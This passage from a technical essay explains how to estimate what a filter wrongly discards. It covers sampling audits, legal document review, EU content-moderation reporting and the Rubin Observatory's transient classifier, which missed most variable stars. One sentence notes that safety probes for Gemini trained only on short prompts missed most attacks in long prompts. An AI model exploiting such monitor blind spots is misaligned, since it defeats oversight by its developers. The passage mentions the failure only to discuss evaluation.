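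Estimating the number of misses is harder than putting a bound on it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) calculates how many randomly sampled items must be labeled to estimate a share to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. The answer is 9,508 if 1% of the items are genuine and 95,941 if 0.1% are. The number of labels needed is roughly 96/p, where p is the share of genuine items, so a share of one in 200,000 would require about 19 million labels.

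### From a sample to an interval for recall

The simplest estimate scales the misses in the sample up to the whole set of discards:

estimated misses = number of discards × (genuine events in the sample / sample size)

estimated recall = genuine events kept / (genuine events kept + estimated misses)

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows that recall estimated from labeled samples can be too high on average. In its example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. If an auditor labels 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 31%. The sample of unretrieved documents contains three relevant ones on average, but about 5% of the time it contains none, and estimated recall is then 100%. A sample with too many relevant documents can't lower the estimate by nearly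 as much.

Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. Reporting an interval removes this incentive, provided the interval reflects the uncertainty. The usual formula, based on a normal distribution, fails when the sample contains no misses, because it gives a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

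Of the methods he compared, Webber recommends one that uses the sample to estimate plausible numbers of relevant documents in each group. It starts from a mild assumption, roughly equivalent to adding half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one to each sample. It then draws many random pairs of plausible numbers, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For the clean sample of 3,000 in the running example, that range is about 10% to 100%.

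### Stratifying the discards by score

Genuine events are usually more common among discards that scored just below the threshold than among those that scored near zero. An auditor can use this by dividing the discards into strata by score, labelling a random sample from each, and adding up the estimates:

estimated misses = Σ Nₕ × (genuine events found in stratum h / nₕ)

Here Nₕ is the number of discards in stratum h, and nₕ is the number labelled. The estimate is correct on average even if the scores are poor, because a person decides each label and each stratum is weighted by its size. The quality of the scores affects only how many labels the audit needs.

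For a given total, the most precise split gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to

Nₕ × √(pₕ (1 − pₕ))

where pₕ is the share of genuine events in the stratum. Suppose a filter has discarded 1,000,000 candidates, including 1,000 genuine events, and 800 of those events are among the 20,000 highest-scoring discards. The table shows the best split for estimating the number of misses to within 20%.

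| Discards | Number | Genuine events | Labels | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 2% | 20,000 | 800 | 6,700 | 34% |
| All others | 980,000 | 200 | 24,100 | 2.5% |

The total is about 30,800 labels, compared with 95,941 for a simple random sample. Most of the 30,800 still go to the low-scoring discards because that stratum is so large, but the auditor labels a much smaller share of it.

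The best split depends on the unknown shares pₕ, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each stratum to estimate them, then use the estimates to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary genuine item and one imaginary spurious item to each pilot sample so that a stratum whose pilot sample contains no genuine items still gets some of the remaining labels.

One test of stratified sampling used 1.7 million comments from news sites, which people had already labelled as toxic or not. A crude keyword filter removed only a third of the toxic comments, so 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. A separate language model scored these remaining comments and sorted them into strata of equal size. The best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Using too many strata wasted labels on pilot samples.

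The language model in that test was much better than the keyword filter at recognizing toxic comments. An operator whose filter is already the best classifier available may save less, because the events the filter misses are the ones that are hardest for it to recognize.

### Confident misses

Stratification helps most when the missed events have fairly high scores. If the filter gives very low scores to some kind of genuine event, those events end up among the low-scoring discards, where the auditor labels the smallest share of candidates. If 800 of the 1,000 missed events in the table had been among the low-scoring discards, the same allocation would still give an estimate that is correct on average, but its margin of error would grow from 20% to about 36%.

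In the running example, the effect is much worse. If all five misses are among the low-scoring discards, labeling 24,100 of those discards has only a 12% chance of finding any. About 88% of audits would find no misses, giving an estimated recall of 100%. Most of the others would find one, which scales up to about 41 misses and a recall of 70%. These estimates average roughly five misses, but an operator who runs a single audit will probably conclude that the filter missed nothing.

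Some auditors label only the borderline discards, since these are the most likely to be genuine. This helps them find individual misses, but it gives a poor estimate of the total because it leaves out genuine events that the classifier confidently discarded. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn of a similar problem when people audit language models by focusing on low-confidence answers. They propose sampling answers at every confidence level and weighting each level's results by the number of answers in it.

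Their tests also show that allocating labels carelessly among strata can be worse than not stratifying. When they used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points with allocation in proportion to stratum size and 4.56 points with equal numbers per stratum. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

Stratifying the discards by evidence the filter did not use offers some protection against confident misses. For example, a classifier that uses light curves may give a high score to a supernova that an image-based filter scored near zero. The second classifier has to score all the discards, or at least a large random sample, but it can do so days later, when more evidence is available.

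### Importance sampling

An auditor can also give each discard its own probability of selection, a method called importance sampling. If the auditor makes n draws, and each draw selects discard i with probability qᵢ, then

estimated misses = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

where the sum covers the discards drawn, and yᵢ is 1 for a genuine event and 0 otherwise. Dividing by qᵢ corrects for the unequal chances, so an event that had little chance of selection counts for more.

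In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) sample discards with qᵢ proportional to the square root of each discard's probability of being genuine. A discard 100 times as likely to be genuine as another is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn. Raw scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the method alternates between labelling a batch and recalibrating the scores with all the labels so far. It estimated the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods.

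Much of this efficiency comes from excluding low-scoring items, even though some may be genuine events. For rare categories, Poms and colleagues sample only from the highest-scoring items, up to a limit that starts at six times the number the classifier accepted and rises with each batch. They acknowledge that this may undersample missed events, but found that the estimates were more accurate overall. In the running example, the filter keeps 195 candidates. After five batches, or 310 labels, the limit would be 3,510 candidates, so the method could not have sampled any of the other 996,490. That may be acceptable for comparing image classifiers, but not for an audit meant to find events that the filter confidently rejected.

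### Elusion tests and stopping rules in legal review

Lawyers face the same problem when a lawsuit requires them to hand over every relevant document in a collection of millions. In technology-assisted review, a classifier ranks the documents, lawyers read the highest-ranked ones, and their decisions retrain the classifier. At some point they stop and discard the unread documents.

An elusion test estimates the share of unread documents that are relevant. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate this share to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to be useful when genuine events are rare. In the running example, 2% of the discards is about 20,000 candidates, 200 times the number of genuine events.

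Estimating recall directly takes many more labels. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which means labelling 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. At the running example's base rate, the sample would need 3.85 million candidates. The figure of 385 assumes the worst case, a recall of 50%. If recall is near 95%, about 73 genuine events are enough, but finding them would still require labelling about 730,000 candidates.

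Checking the estimate repeatedly introduces another error. Many review teams label a random sample in advance, then check after each batch what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has found. They stop the first time this share reaches their target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that true recall then tends to fall below the target, because the team is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. With a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

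They solve this by deciding in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must find before it stops. Under an earlier rule, which they show is a special case of their own, a team draws random documents until ten are relevant and stops the review only when it has found all ten. If the review has found only 70% of all relevant documents, the probability that it has found all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so a team that stops then can be more than 95% confident that recall exceeds 70%. A 90% target requires 29 relevant documents, as in the Neyman-Pearson method described earlier. In the running example, finding 29 genuine events at random would require about 290,000 labels.

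Lewis and colleagues also found that using the smallest possible sample usually increases the total amount of reviewing. A team that stops only after finding all ten relevant documents in its sample will have reached an average recall of 91%, far above its 70% target, and will have read many documents unnecessarily. If the sample had 100 relevant documents, the team could stop at an average recall of just under 80% and be equally confident of having met the target.

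The same bias arises when an operator lowers a filter's threshold in steps until the estimated recall is high enough, or repeats an audit until the filter passes. A bad filter with a 5% chance of passing each audit has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 independent audits.

An audit can also trigger repairs. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) describes a database system that uses a language model to find documents matching a written description. To save computation, the system skips documents that seem irrelevant based on earlier searches. It then checks a random sample of the skipped documents and calculates a lower bound on recall. If the bound is below the target, the system runs the language model on more of the skipped documents, if necessary on nearly all of them. Wrong guesses about what to skip therefore increase computing time rather than reduce recall.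 On large labelled collections, the system still made between 2.4 and 15.4 times fewer calls to the language model. Recall is measured against the language model's own answers, so labels are easy to obtain but the model's mistakes are not counted.

### Injection and recovery

Injecting artificial events into live data avoids the search for rare ones, because the operator already knows where they are. The operator adds them before the detector runs, lets the whole system process them, and counts how many it keeps:

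estimated recall = injected events kept / injected events

If the system keeps 950 of 1,000 injected events, estimated recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If it keeps every injected event, 29 injections are enough to certify 90% recall, whereas certifying it by sampling discards would take 238,000 discards with no genuine events among them. Injection can also show where events are lost. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues injected sources into the Subaru telescope's images, the detector missed 42% of them, so those sources never reached a filter.

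Recall measured on injected events applies only to the mixture that the operator injected. Suppose a system keeps 99% of bright events and 60% of faint ones. Its recall is 95% if nine in ten events are bright, but about 80% if half are. Operators should therefore report recall separately for each brightness or type of event, then weight the results by how common each really is. They usually know this mixture only roughly, because the system tends to miss the events that would reveal it.

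Like injected training examples, injection tests cover only the kinds of event that someone thought to simulate (the next section describes an example from the Rubin Observatory). They are especially weak evidence if the same simulator produced the filter's training examples. A discard audit takes more work but can find events that nobody expected.

### Comparison with an independent detector

A second detector that watches the same events can show what the first one missed. Ecologists call this approach capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the filter keeps A genuine events, the other detector finds B, and both find C, then

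estimated recall of the filter = C / B

estimated total number of events = A × B / C

Suppose the filter kept 95 genuine events in a day. Another telescope found 40 of that day's genuine events, and the filter had kept 38 of them. The filter's estimated recall is 38 / 40, or 95%, and the estimated total is 95 × 40 / 38, or 100, so the filter discarded an estimated 5 genuine events. With only 40 events for comparison, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 83% to 99%.

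This calculation assumes that the other detector is no more likely to find the events the filter kept than those it missed. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones. For example, if there are 50 bright and 50 faint events, and the filter keeps all the bright ones and 10 of the faint ones, its true recall is 60%. If the other detector finds 40 bright events and 5 faint ones, the filter will typically have kept 41 of those 45. The estimated recall is then 91%, and the estimated total is 66 events instead of 100.

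Comparing bright and faint events separately would correct the error in this example, but the estimate for faint events would depend on only five events. Neither comparison can count events that both detectors always miss. A second detector that relies on a different physical signal is much more useful than a different program running on the same data.

The second list must also not depend on the first. Astronomers can compare a survey with an international register of transients, as Takahashi and colleagues did for Tomo-e Gozen, but the survey may have reported some of those transients itself. If 20 of the 40 events in the earlier example came from the survey's own reports, those 20 match automatically. Only 18 of the other 20 match, so excluding the survey's own reports lowers estimated recall from 95% to 90%.

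### Reports from outside

Victims, customers and other observers sometimes report an event that the system missed. Each confirmed report proves at least one miss and gives people an example to study. But the number of reports is a poor guide to recall, because it also depends on how often people notice and report missed events. (A later section covers employee reports as a check on an AI monitor.)

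In the running example, the filter misses about 150 events a month. If people report 2% of missed events, the operator receives about three reports. A filter that missed 1,500 events would produce the same three reports if people reported only 0.2% of them, and some events, such as data theft, may go unnoticed for years. Reports are more useful for spotting changes. A jump from three a month to 30 is a good reason to run an audit, even if nobody knows the reporting rate.

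### Verifying only the kept candidates

If people check only the candidates that the filter kept, every genuine event they know about is one it kept, and the filter's measured recall is 100%. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when a classifier's decision affects whether anyone learns the true answer. The same happens in medicine when only patients who test positive have a biopsy.

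When auditors check only a sample of the discards, the recall estimate has to account for the sampling rate. Suppose a filter keeps 50 of 100 genuine events, and auditors verify every kept candidate and a random 1% of the discards. That sample contains 0.5 missed events on average, so pooling the verified cases gives a recall of 50 / 50.5, or 99%. Counting each missed event in the sample as 100, because auditors checked one discard in 100, gives the correct 50%.

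This correction requires a random sample of the discards, or at least a known probability of selection for each one. If analysts choose which discards to check by instinct, those probabilities are unknown, so nobody knows how to weight the results. Choi and colleagues point out that, without random sampling, labels for some items don't limit how many of the others could be wrong.

Training labels have the same gap when they come only from kept candidates, as with the expert labels described earlier. Adding the discard audit's labels to the training set would help, but the operator would then need fresh labels to test the new filter.

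### Mistakes by the labeller

Labellers can make mistakes too, and when genuine events are this rare, even a very low error rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If a labeller mistakes one in 1,000 spurious discards for a genuine event, an audit of 238,000 discards will produce about 238 false finds and about one real one. Scaling these finds up to all the discards gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses and a recall of 9%, although the true recall is 95%.

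If the labeller's own error rates are known, a standard formula corrects for them. Choi and colleagues use it for audits in which a language model does the labelling:

true share = (q − α) / (s − α)

For a discard audit, q is the share of discards labelled genuine, α is the labeller's false-positive rate, and s is the labeller's recall. In the example, q is about 0.1005% and α is 0.1%, so the estimate depends on a difference much smaller than either rate. If α could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.11%, the estimated number of discarded genuine events ranges from below zero to about 105.

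Having experts recheck every apparent find works better. There would be only about 240, and the experts could use evidence that the first labeller lacked. Rechecking does not recover genuine events that the labeller called spurious, but these usually distort the estimate less. A labeller with 80% recall would reduce the apparent number of misses from five to four, raising the filter's estimated recall only from 95% to 96%. The error is larger if the labeller and the filter find the same events difficult, as they may if both see only the same images. If the labeller recognized only one in five of the filter's misses, the filter's estimated recall would be 99%.

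Language models could label far more discards than people can, but measuring the models' errors also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit of the answers. On a harder test that included images, none did.

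### Measuring recall under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The law does not define accuracy, and the ordinary definition would hide most failures. The keyword filter that Wei and colleagues tested was nearly 95% accurate, even though it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments.

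Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report precision and recall instead. They argue that, in legal terms, a platform with low precision is interfering with lawful speech, and one with low recall is failing to protect people from discriminatory content. Platforms would estimate recall by labelling a stratified sample of the content that stayed online. Wei and colleagues also treat the cost of labelling as a legal question, because EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business and a reporting duty must not be too burdensome.

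Regulators would still have to decide what to count. A platform could measure recall for illegal content or for breaches of its own rules, which its staff can judge more easily. It could sample all visible content or only content that users have reported. Reported content probably contains a higher share of violations, so it would need fewer labels, but a sample of it would miss violations that nobody reported.

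To show that the method is practical, Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderation had removed from six Reddit communities, labelling 400 of the remaining comments in each. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics community to 84% in one for legal advice. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks. The removals also included decisions by human moderators, which the law's accuracy requirement does not cover.

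The published intervals look too narrow. For the legal-advice community, the paper puts recall at 81% to 86%, but that estimate is based on six attacks found among 400 comments. An ordinary 95% interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which would put recall between about 72% and 94%. By the paper's calculations, estimating the share of remaining attacks in this community to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels with stratification, or 7,600 without it. Across the six communities, stratification would reduce the number of labels by 15% to 42%.

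*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced standard reporting templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. The templates require accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that wording makes the recall figure meaningless, because removed content includes nothing that the classifier missed. Platforms have to describe how they calculated their figures, but the instructions do not require them to sample what stayed online.

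In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the accuracy information that platforms have published so far "essentially meaningless". He notes that experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing precision and recall in 2019, and that the company still had not done so more than six years later. Davy also argues that the Commission's regulation did not address how the metrics are defined. This is a little harsh, since the templates do name precision and recall, but they let platforms choose how to measure them.

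In the templates, platforms must also report a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views, and this may prove more useful. Wei and colleagues explain that recall can be calculated from the share of violations among the content that remains and the number of correct removals. If violations make up 0.2% of what remains, and correct removals amount to 0.3% of everything posted, recall is about 60%. But a share of views can't simply replace a share of posts in this calculation, because one popular post can account for millions of views.

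## How a filter that passes its tests can miss a whole kind of event

The recall measured in a test is an average over the kinds of genuine event in the test set, weighted by how common each kind is there:

overall recall = Σ (share of test events that are of kind k) × (recall for kind k)

If a kind of event is missing from the test set, a filter can discard nearly every such event in operation without affecting its test result. This happened at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, whose staff have published results, good and bad, for three successive versions of its filter.

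### Rubin's requirement and its three models

The Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey will photograph the whole southern sky every three or four nights. Its software subtracts an older template image from each new one and flags every source at least five times stronger than the noise. The observatory expects this to produce about 10 million alerts a night. The alerts go to seven services called brokers, which classify them and send them to astronomers.

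Before an alert goes out, the filter gives the detection a "reliability" score between 0 and 1. For detections six times stronger than the noise, the observatory's specification, quoted by Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*, requires a score threshold that gives at least 90% completeness for transients and at least 95% purity. Both figures are averages over the whole survey, so a filter could meet the requirement while discarding every event of a kind that makes up less than a tenth of the total.

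Rubin also has to send 98% of its alerts within 60 seconds of reading out the camera, which favours a small network. The filter takes the same three types of image as braai, the ZTF filter described earlier, but has three convolutional layers instead of four. All three versions share this design and differ only in their training.

| Version | Training data | In use for alerts from | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
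| 0.1 | Simulated images, then images from a small commissioning camera, both with injected stars | September 2025 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Version 0.1, retrained on detections from the main camera that volunteers had labelled | 18 February 2026 | 0.1, then 0.5 from 24 February |
| 0.3 | Version 0.1, retrained on the same volunteer labels and some of the commissioning-camera injections | 9 July 2026 | 0.5 |

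Public alerts began on 24 February 2026, the day the cutoff rose to 0.5. Until then, the brokers had received alerts only for technical tests.

### Variable stars

Version 0.1 had 97.0% completeness and 98.9% purity on test data from the same collection as its training data. On a second test set, where all the genuine examples were injected stars, it had 98.3% completeness and 97.9% purity. Both results were well above the requirement.

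The staff then tested the classifier on real detections from the commissioning camera, as Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues (2026) report in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1*. They identified Solar System objects from their known orbits. To find transients and variable stars, 35 people labelled more than 11,000 randomly chosen detections by eye. The table shows the share of each kind that scored above 0.5.

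| Kind of event | Detections | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Solar System objects | 5,988 | 93.5% |
| Transients | 99 | 73.7% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% |

Recall across all three rows was about 89%, close to the required 90%, because most of the detections are asteroids. For the 415 transients and variable stars, it was about 20%. Only one person looked at each detection, so some of the 316 "variable stars" may really be artefacts. But for the filter's true recall on variable stars to reach 90%, nearly all of the 305 it rejected would have to be artefacts.

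The training set had no injected variable stars because technical constraints kept the team from making them. The stars it did inject added light where the template image showed empty sky or a galaxy. A variable star changes brightness where the template already shows a star, which is also where an imperfect subtraction leaves residue. Bright stars were the main source of artefacts in these data, so the network probably learned to treat anything left on top of a star as spurious.

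Two other features of the training may have made this worse. In the first stage, the team drew its spurious examples at random from the detections it had not injected, which would have mislabeled any genuine variable star among them as spurious. The training set also had no negative sources, which appear when an object is fainter than in the template, and version 0.1 scored all such sources below 0.5. Variable stars are often fainter than in the template, but often brighter too, so the lack of negative sources explains only part of the loss.

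The team had expected the problem. In *Real/bogus classification for variable stars*, a 2025 thread on the observatory's forum, kkruszynska asked about a figure of 4% from a conference talk and was told that the team knew variable stars "were unlikely to perform well" because of the limited training set. The probes for Gemini that were trained only on short prompts failed in much the same way, missing most attacks in long ones.

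Finding such a failure requires measuring recall separately for each kind of event, using examples that the filter played no part in choosing. Each kind needs enough examples of its own, because even with 99 transients, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 64% to 81%. For the rarest kinds, astronomers may not even have the 29 examples needed to certify 90% recall.

Outside catalogues can supply the examples. In *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates*, Ngeow, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) searched Rubin's alerts for 103 catalogued candidates for RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate regularly. By 8 May 2026, while version 0.2 was in use, 88 had alerts, and 40 of those had at least 50 detections. From the changes in brightness, they confirmed 32 of the 40 as RR Lyrae stars. Rubin was therefore no longer discarding nearly all detections of variable stars, but the study cannot be used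 to calculate the filter's recall because it counts stars, not the detections that the filter rejected.

Nine of the 15 candidates without alerts lay well inside the observed fields. Most of those nine had low scores in the original catalogues and may not be variable. Alternatively, Rubin may not yet have had template images for them. Losses can also occur after Rubin's filter. The broker ALeRCE labelled one of the confirmed stars "bogus", although it had 504 detections.

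Later alerts also contain variable stars. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) searches eleven nights of these alerts for unknown asteroids and finds that the main contaminants are stationary sources, such as a variable star detected several times in one night.

### Faint sources and shared labelling mistakes

To get real examples of more kinds of event, the team uploaded about 242,000 of the main camera's detections to Zooniverse in November 2025. Most matched a catalogue of Solar System objects, stars, galaxies or reported transients. Volunteers saw the three images of each detection and had to label it "real" or "bogus", with no option to skip.

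Acero-Cuellar and colleagues weighted each volunteer according to how often that person agreed with expert labels on a reference set. They kept only the detections whose combined label had stayed confident over the last three votes, which left 8,236 real detections and 40,402 bogus ones. They drew a balanced set from these, with 13,178 examples for training version 0.2 and 3,294 for validation and testing.

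The resulting filter scored faint sources low. On injected stars, whose true class is certain, version 0.2's score rose steadily with brightness until the signal was about 12 times the noise. The team attributes this to the volunteers' labels. Like the volunteers, experts tended to call faint detections bogus, even those that matched a catalogued object.

Collecting more votes would not have removed this bias, because averaging cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person. The weighting could even have strengthened the bias, since a volunteer who correctly called a faint asteroid real would have lost weight whenever an expert had called it bogus.

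A test set labelled in the same way also hides the mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 genuine events are faint, and the labellers mark half of the faint ones as artefacts. A filter that has learned to reproduce these labels discards those 100 events and keeps the other 900. The test counts the 100 as correct rejections, so measured recall is 900 out of 900, or 100%, while true recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

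The mistake shows up with injected sources because their labels don't depend on human judgment. Comparing scores for injected sources of different brightness showed that the scores depended on brightness in version 0.2, and adding injections to the training data reduced that dependence in version 0.3. For asteroids, labels based on predicted positions would also avoid the need for anyone to judge the image.

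The volunteer labels could hide a similar problem with variable stars. Almost 80% of the "real" training examples were Solar System objects, and only about 10% (some 660) were variable objects that matched the Gaia space telescope's catalogue. About 60% of the "bogus" examples (some 3,900) also matched that catalogue. The team attributes most of these to bad subtractions, which is plausible. Even so, the filter was trained on about six spurious examples on catalogued stars for every genuine one. The team has plotted version 0.3's completeness for each source of detections, but it used volunteer labels, so the plot would not reveal any variable stars that volunteers had mistaken for bad subtractions.

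### A change of camera

The team also injected stars into main-camera images of COSMOS, a well-studied field, and kept them out of all training. The table gives, for each version, the point where purity and completeness are equal.

| Version | Purity and completeness | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.907 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.501 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 0.785 |

No version would reach both 90% completeness and 95% purity in this test at any threshold. Raising the threshold above the balance point lowers completeness further, and lowering it should reduce purity. The filter may still meet the formal requirement, because the test covers only one field and includes detections between five and six times the noise, which the requirement excludes.

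Version 0.1 comes first in the table, although it rejected 96.5% of variable stars. The test favoured it because the injected stars resembled those in its training data. A team that chose its filter by this test alone would have gone back to the version with the worst known failure.

The drop from earlier results is a sign of distribution shift. Version 0.1 had purity and completeness of about 98% on injections into commissioning-camera images, compared with 87% for the main camera. Version 0.3 fell from 97.5% to 84%. The main camera is far larger than the commissioning camera, which had only nine detectors. Some of the difference may come from the choice of field or the way the team injected the stars rather than the camera.

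Such shifts continue after a telescope enters service. *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), a draft description of the alert system, notes that calibration, image quality and software were under substantial development during the early months. A filter's test results from the first month may therefore be out of date by the sixth.

Operators can detect this kind of drift by repeating the same injections at regular intervals and comparing recall at each brightness. A small number of injections is enough to reveal a large change. A filter that normally keeps 98% of injected stars should lose about two in 100. Losing 13, the average for a filter with 87% recall, is far more than chance would explain. The recipe for the injections has to stay fixed, because fainter or more difficult injections would also lower recall.

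The distribution of scores over all detections is easier to monitor because this requires no labels or injections. Rubin's scores mostly lie near 0 or 1, but each version also has a third peak, at about 0.5 for version 0.1 and about 0.3 for the other two. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues traced this peak to images with blank rows or columns. Version 0.1 let these detections through because its cutoff was 0.1, but the later versions use a cutoff of 0.5 and discard most of them, whether or not the source is genuine.

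A stable score distribution is much weaker evidence. In the running example, if the scores of all 100 genuine candidates fell from 0.9 to 0.1, only 0.01% of the distribution would change. Tracking the scores of events already known to be genuine is more useful. Rubin's software can match detections with known asteroids every night, and the share scoring above the cutoff would give a running estimate of recall with little extra work, though only for asteroids.

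Either kind of monitoring requires recording which version produced each score. A score of 0.6 is above the balance point for version 0.2 but well below it for versions 0.1 and 0.3, so an astronomer who keeps the same cutoff through an update may suddenly see more or fewer events even though the sky hasn't changed. Rubin began including the version number in each record around the time it deployed version 0.3.

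### Purity in the live stream

On a balanced test set with volunteer labels, version 0.3 had 93.1% purity and 93.1% completeness at a threshold of 0.596. With 1,000 genuine and 1,000 spurious detections, that means keeping 931 genuine ones and 69 spurious ones. But in the commissioning data, before any filtering, staff found about nine artefacts for every genuine source. At that ratio, 1,000 genuine detections come with 9,000 spurious ones, of which the filter would keep 621:

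purity = 931 / (931 + 621) = 60%

A stricter threshold helps only a little. On the same balanced set, thresholds between 0.808 and 0.833 met both parts of the requirement. A filter with exactly 90% completeness and 95% purity on that set would have a purity of about 68% with nine artefacts per genuine source. Reaching 95% purity at that ratio would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, roughly a ninth of the rate implied by the balanced result.

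The true purity of the alerts could be higher or lower than 60%. It could be higher because other checks remove some artefacts, including cosmic rays and satellites, and the team expected fewer artefacts from the main camera. The volunteers' "bogus" examples were also probably harder to reject than ordinary artefacts, since version 0.1 had scored about a quarter of them between 0.5 and 0.9. It could be lower because the test left out detections on which the volunteers did not reach a stable, confident verdict, which makes the test easier than the live stream. Labelling a random sample of alerts would allow a direct estimate. The June 2026 draft of *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* has headings for alert purity and completeness, but no results under them.

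This evidence suggests that separating real from bogus detections is not a finished task. Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues reviewed the field in *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, published in December 2025, before the public alerts began. They write that "one could call real/bogus a 'solved problem'" because classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy, but add that there is still demand for improvement and that developers usually have to build a new training set for each survey.

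An accuracy of 99% would not be enough for Rubin. With nine artefacts per genuine source and a 1% error rate in each class, purity is 92%, below the required 95%. A filter could also be 99% accurate while discarding every event of a kind that made up a tenth of genuine events, because that kind would be only 1% of all detections. The claim is reasonable for an established survey whose staff have had years to collect examples from their own camera, but not for a new instrument. According to the review itself, there is "no substitute for operating on real-time data streams".

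At least one broker, Lasair, describes Rubin's score in its documentation for *r0b* as "very useful for first cuts" but "not sufficient" to give an astronomer who studies transients a clean enough stream. *r0b* is a second filter that runs after Rubin's and combines Rubin's score with other information in each alert. It builds on Stevance (2025), which used decision trees for ATLAS, another sky survey. The trees rank alerts by how likely they are to be real and to lie outside our galaxy, and update the ranking as new observations arrive.

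Lasair's complaint is about purity, so it supports the calculation above but does not show how many genuine events Rubin discards. The documentation gives no performance figures and warns that the new filter is unsuitable for Solar System objects and for active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies. Anyone who applied the filter to every alert could lose both kinds of object.

### Detections below the cutoff

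Since 24 February 2026, Rubin Observatory has issued no alerts for detections with a reliability score below 0.5. Its *Filtering and Reliability Scoring* advises astronomers to check how this affects the objects they study. They can apply a stricter cutoff to the alerts they receive, but not a looser one. ZTF keeps every candidate and lets its users choose the cutoff. Rubin's first data preview included the score as a column in its catalogue, and the observatory's *Recalculate reliability scores* shows users how to recompute it.

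Losing even one detection can matter. Lasair lists an object that Rubin first detected on 20 February 2026, with a score of 0.27, when the cutoff was still 0.1. Four more detections on 25 February scored between 0.88 and 0.96. With the present cutoff, the first alert would have come five days later, too late to observe the start of an explosion. The first detection was fainter than the later ones, at about seven times the noise compared with ten or eleven. This fits version 0.2's bias, although Rubin took the first image through a different colour filter. Lasair's own filter scored the object at only 0.29, so it may be an artefact.

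According to Rubin Observatory's documentation, *FilterDiaSourceReliabilityTask*, the software that applies the cutoff returns the rejected detections as a separate catalogue. If staff store that catalogue, they can do the discard audits described in the previous section. Outside astronomers probably cannot, because the public archive described in Rubin Observatory's *Alert packets* (2026) stores alerts as transmitted, which would leave out anything the filter had stopped.

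Rubin repeats the image subtraction for its annual data releases, so detections that were rejected the first time may be recovered. That is soon enough for a catalogue of variable stars, but months too late to point another telescope at a fading supernova. Outsiders must also wait to check the main camera's data, because the early version of *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 2* (2026) does not include difference images, which are to follow in the full release.

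Acero-Cuellar and colleagues explain that the cutoff limits the load on the alert database and the number of artefacts that reach brokers. They expect to lower the cutoff in future versions.

### Retraining on what the filter kept

A filter's mistakes can also affect the training data for the next version. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of 900 common events and 20% of 100 unusual ones. Reviewers then see 855 common events and 20 unusual ones, so the unusual kind makes up only 2.3% of the new genuine labels instead of 10%. If the next version, with so few examples to learn from, keeps only 10 of 100 unusual events and still keeps 855 common ones, the unusual kind falls to 1.2% of the genuine labels for the version after that.

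The second version of the filter discards half of the unusual events that the first let through, but overall recall falls only from 87.5% to 86.5%. A test set built from the same reviews would not show even this small drop, because it does not contain the discarded events.

Rubin's team partly avoided this problem. Most of the detections it chose for the Zooniverse project came from matches with catalogues, which can include events that the old filter would have rejected. The team chose another 49,933, about a fifth of the total, because version 0.1 had scored them between 0.5 and 0.9. If it had chosen all the detections this way, very few would have been variable stars, since version 0.1 scored 96.5% of variable stars below 0.5. The team also plans to use more recent injections in future training.

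Catalogues and injections supply examples only of known kinds of event. To keep the filter from repeatedly discarding other kinds, developers also need to audit what it discards and train it on the resulting labels.

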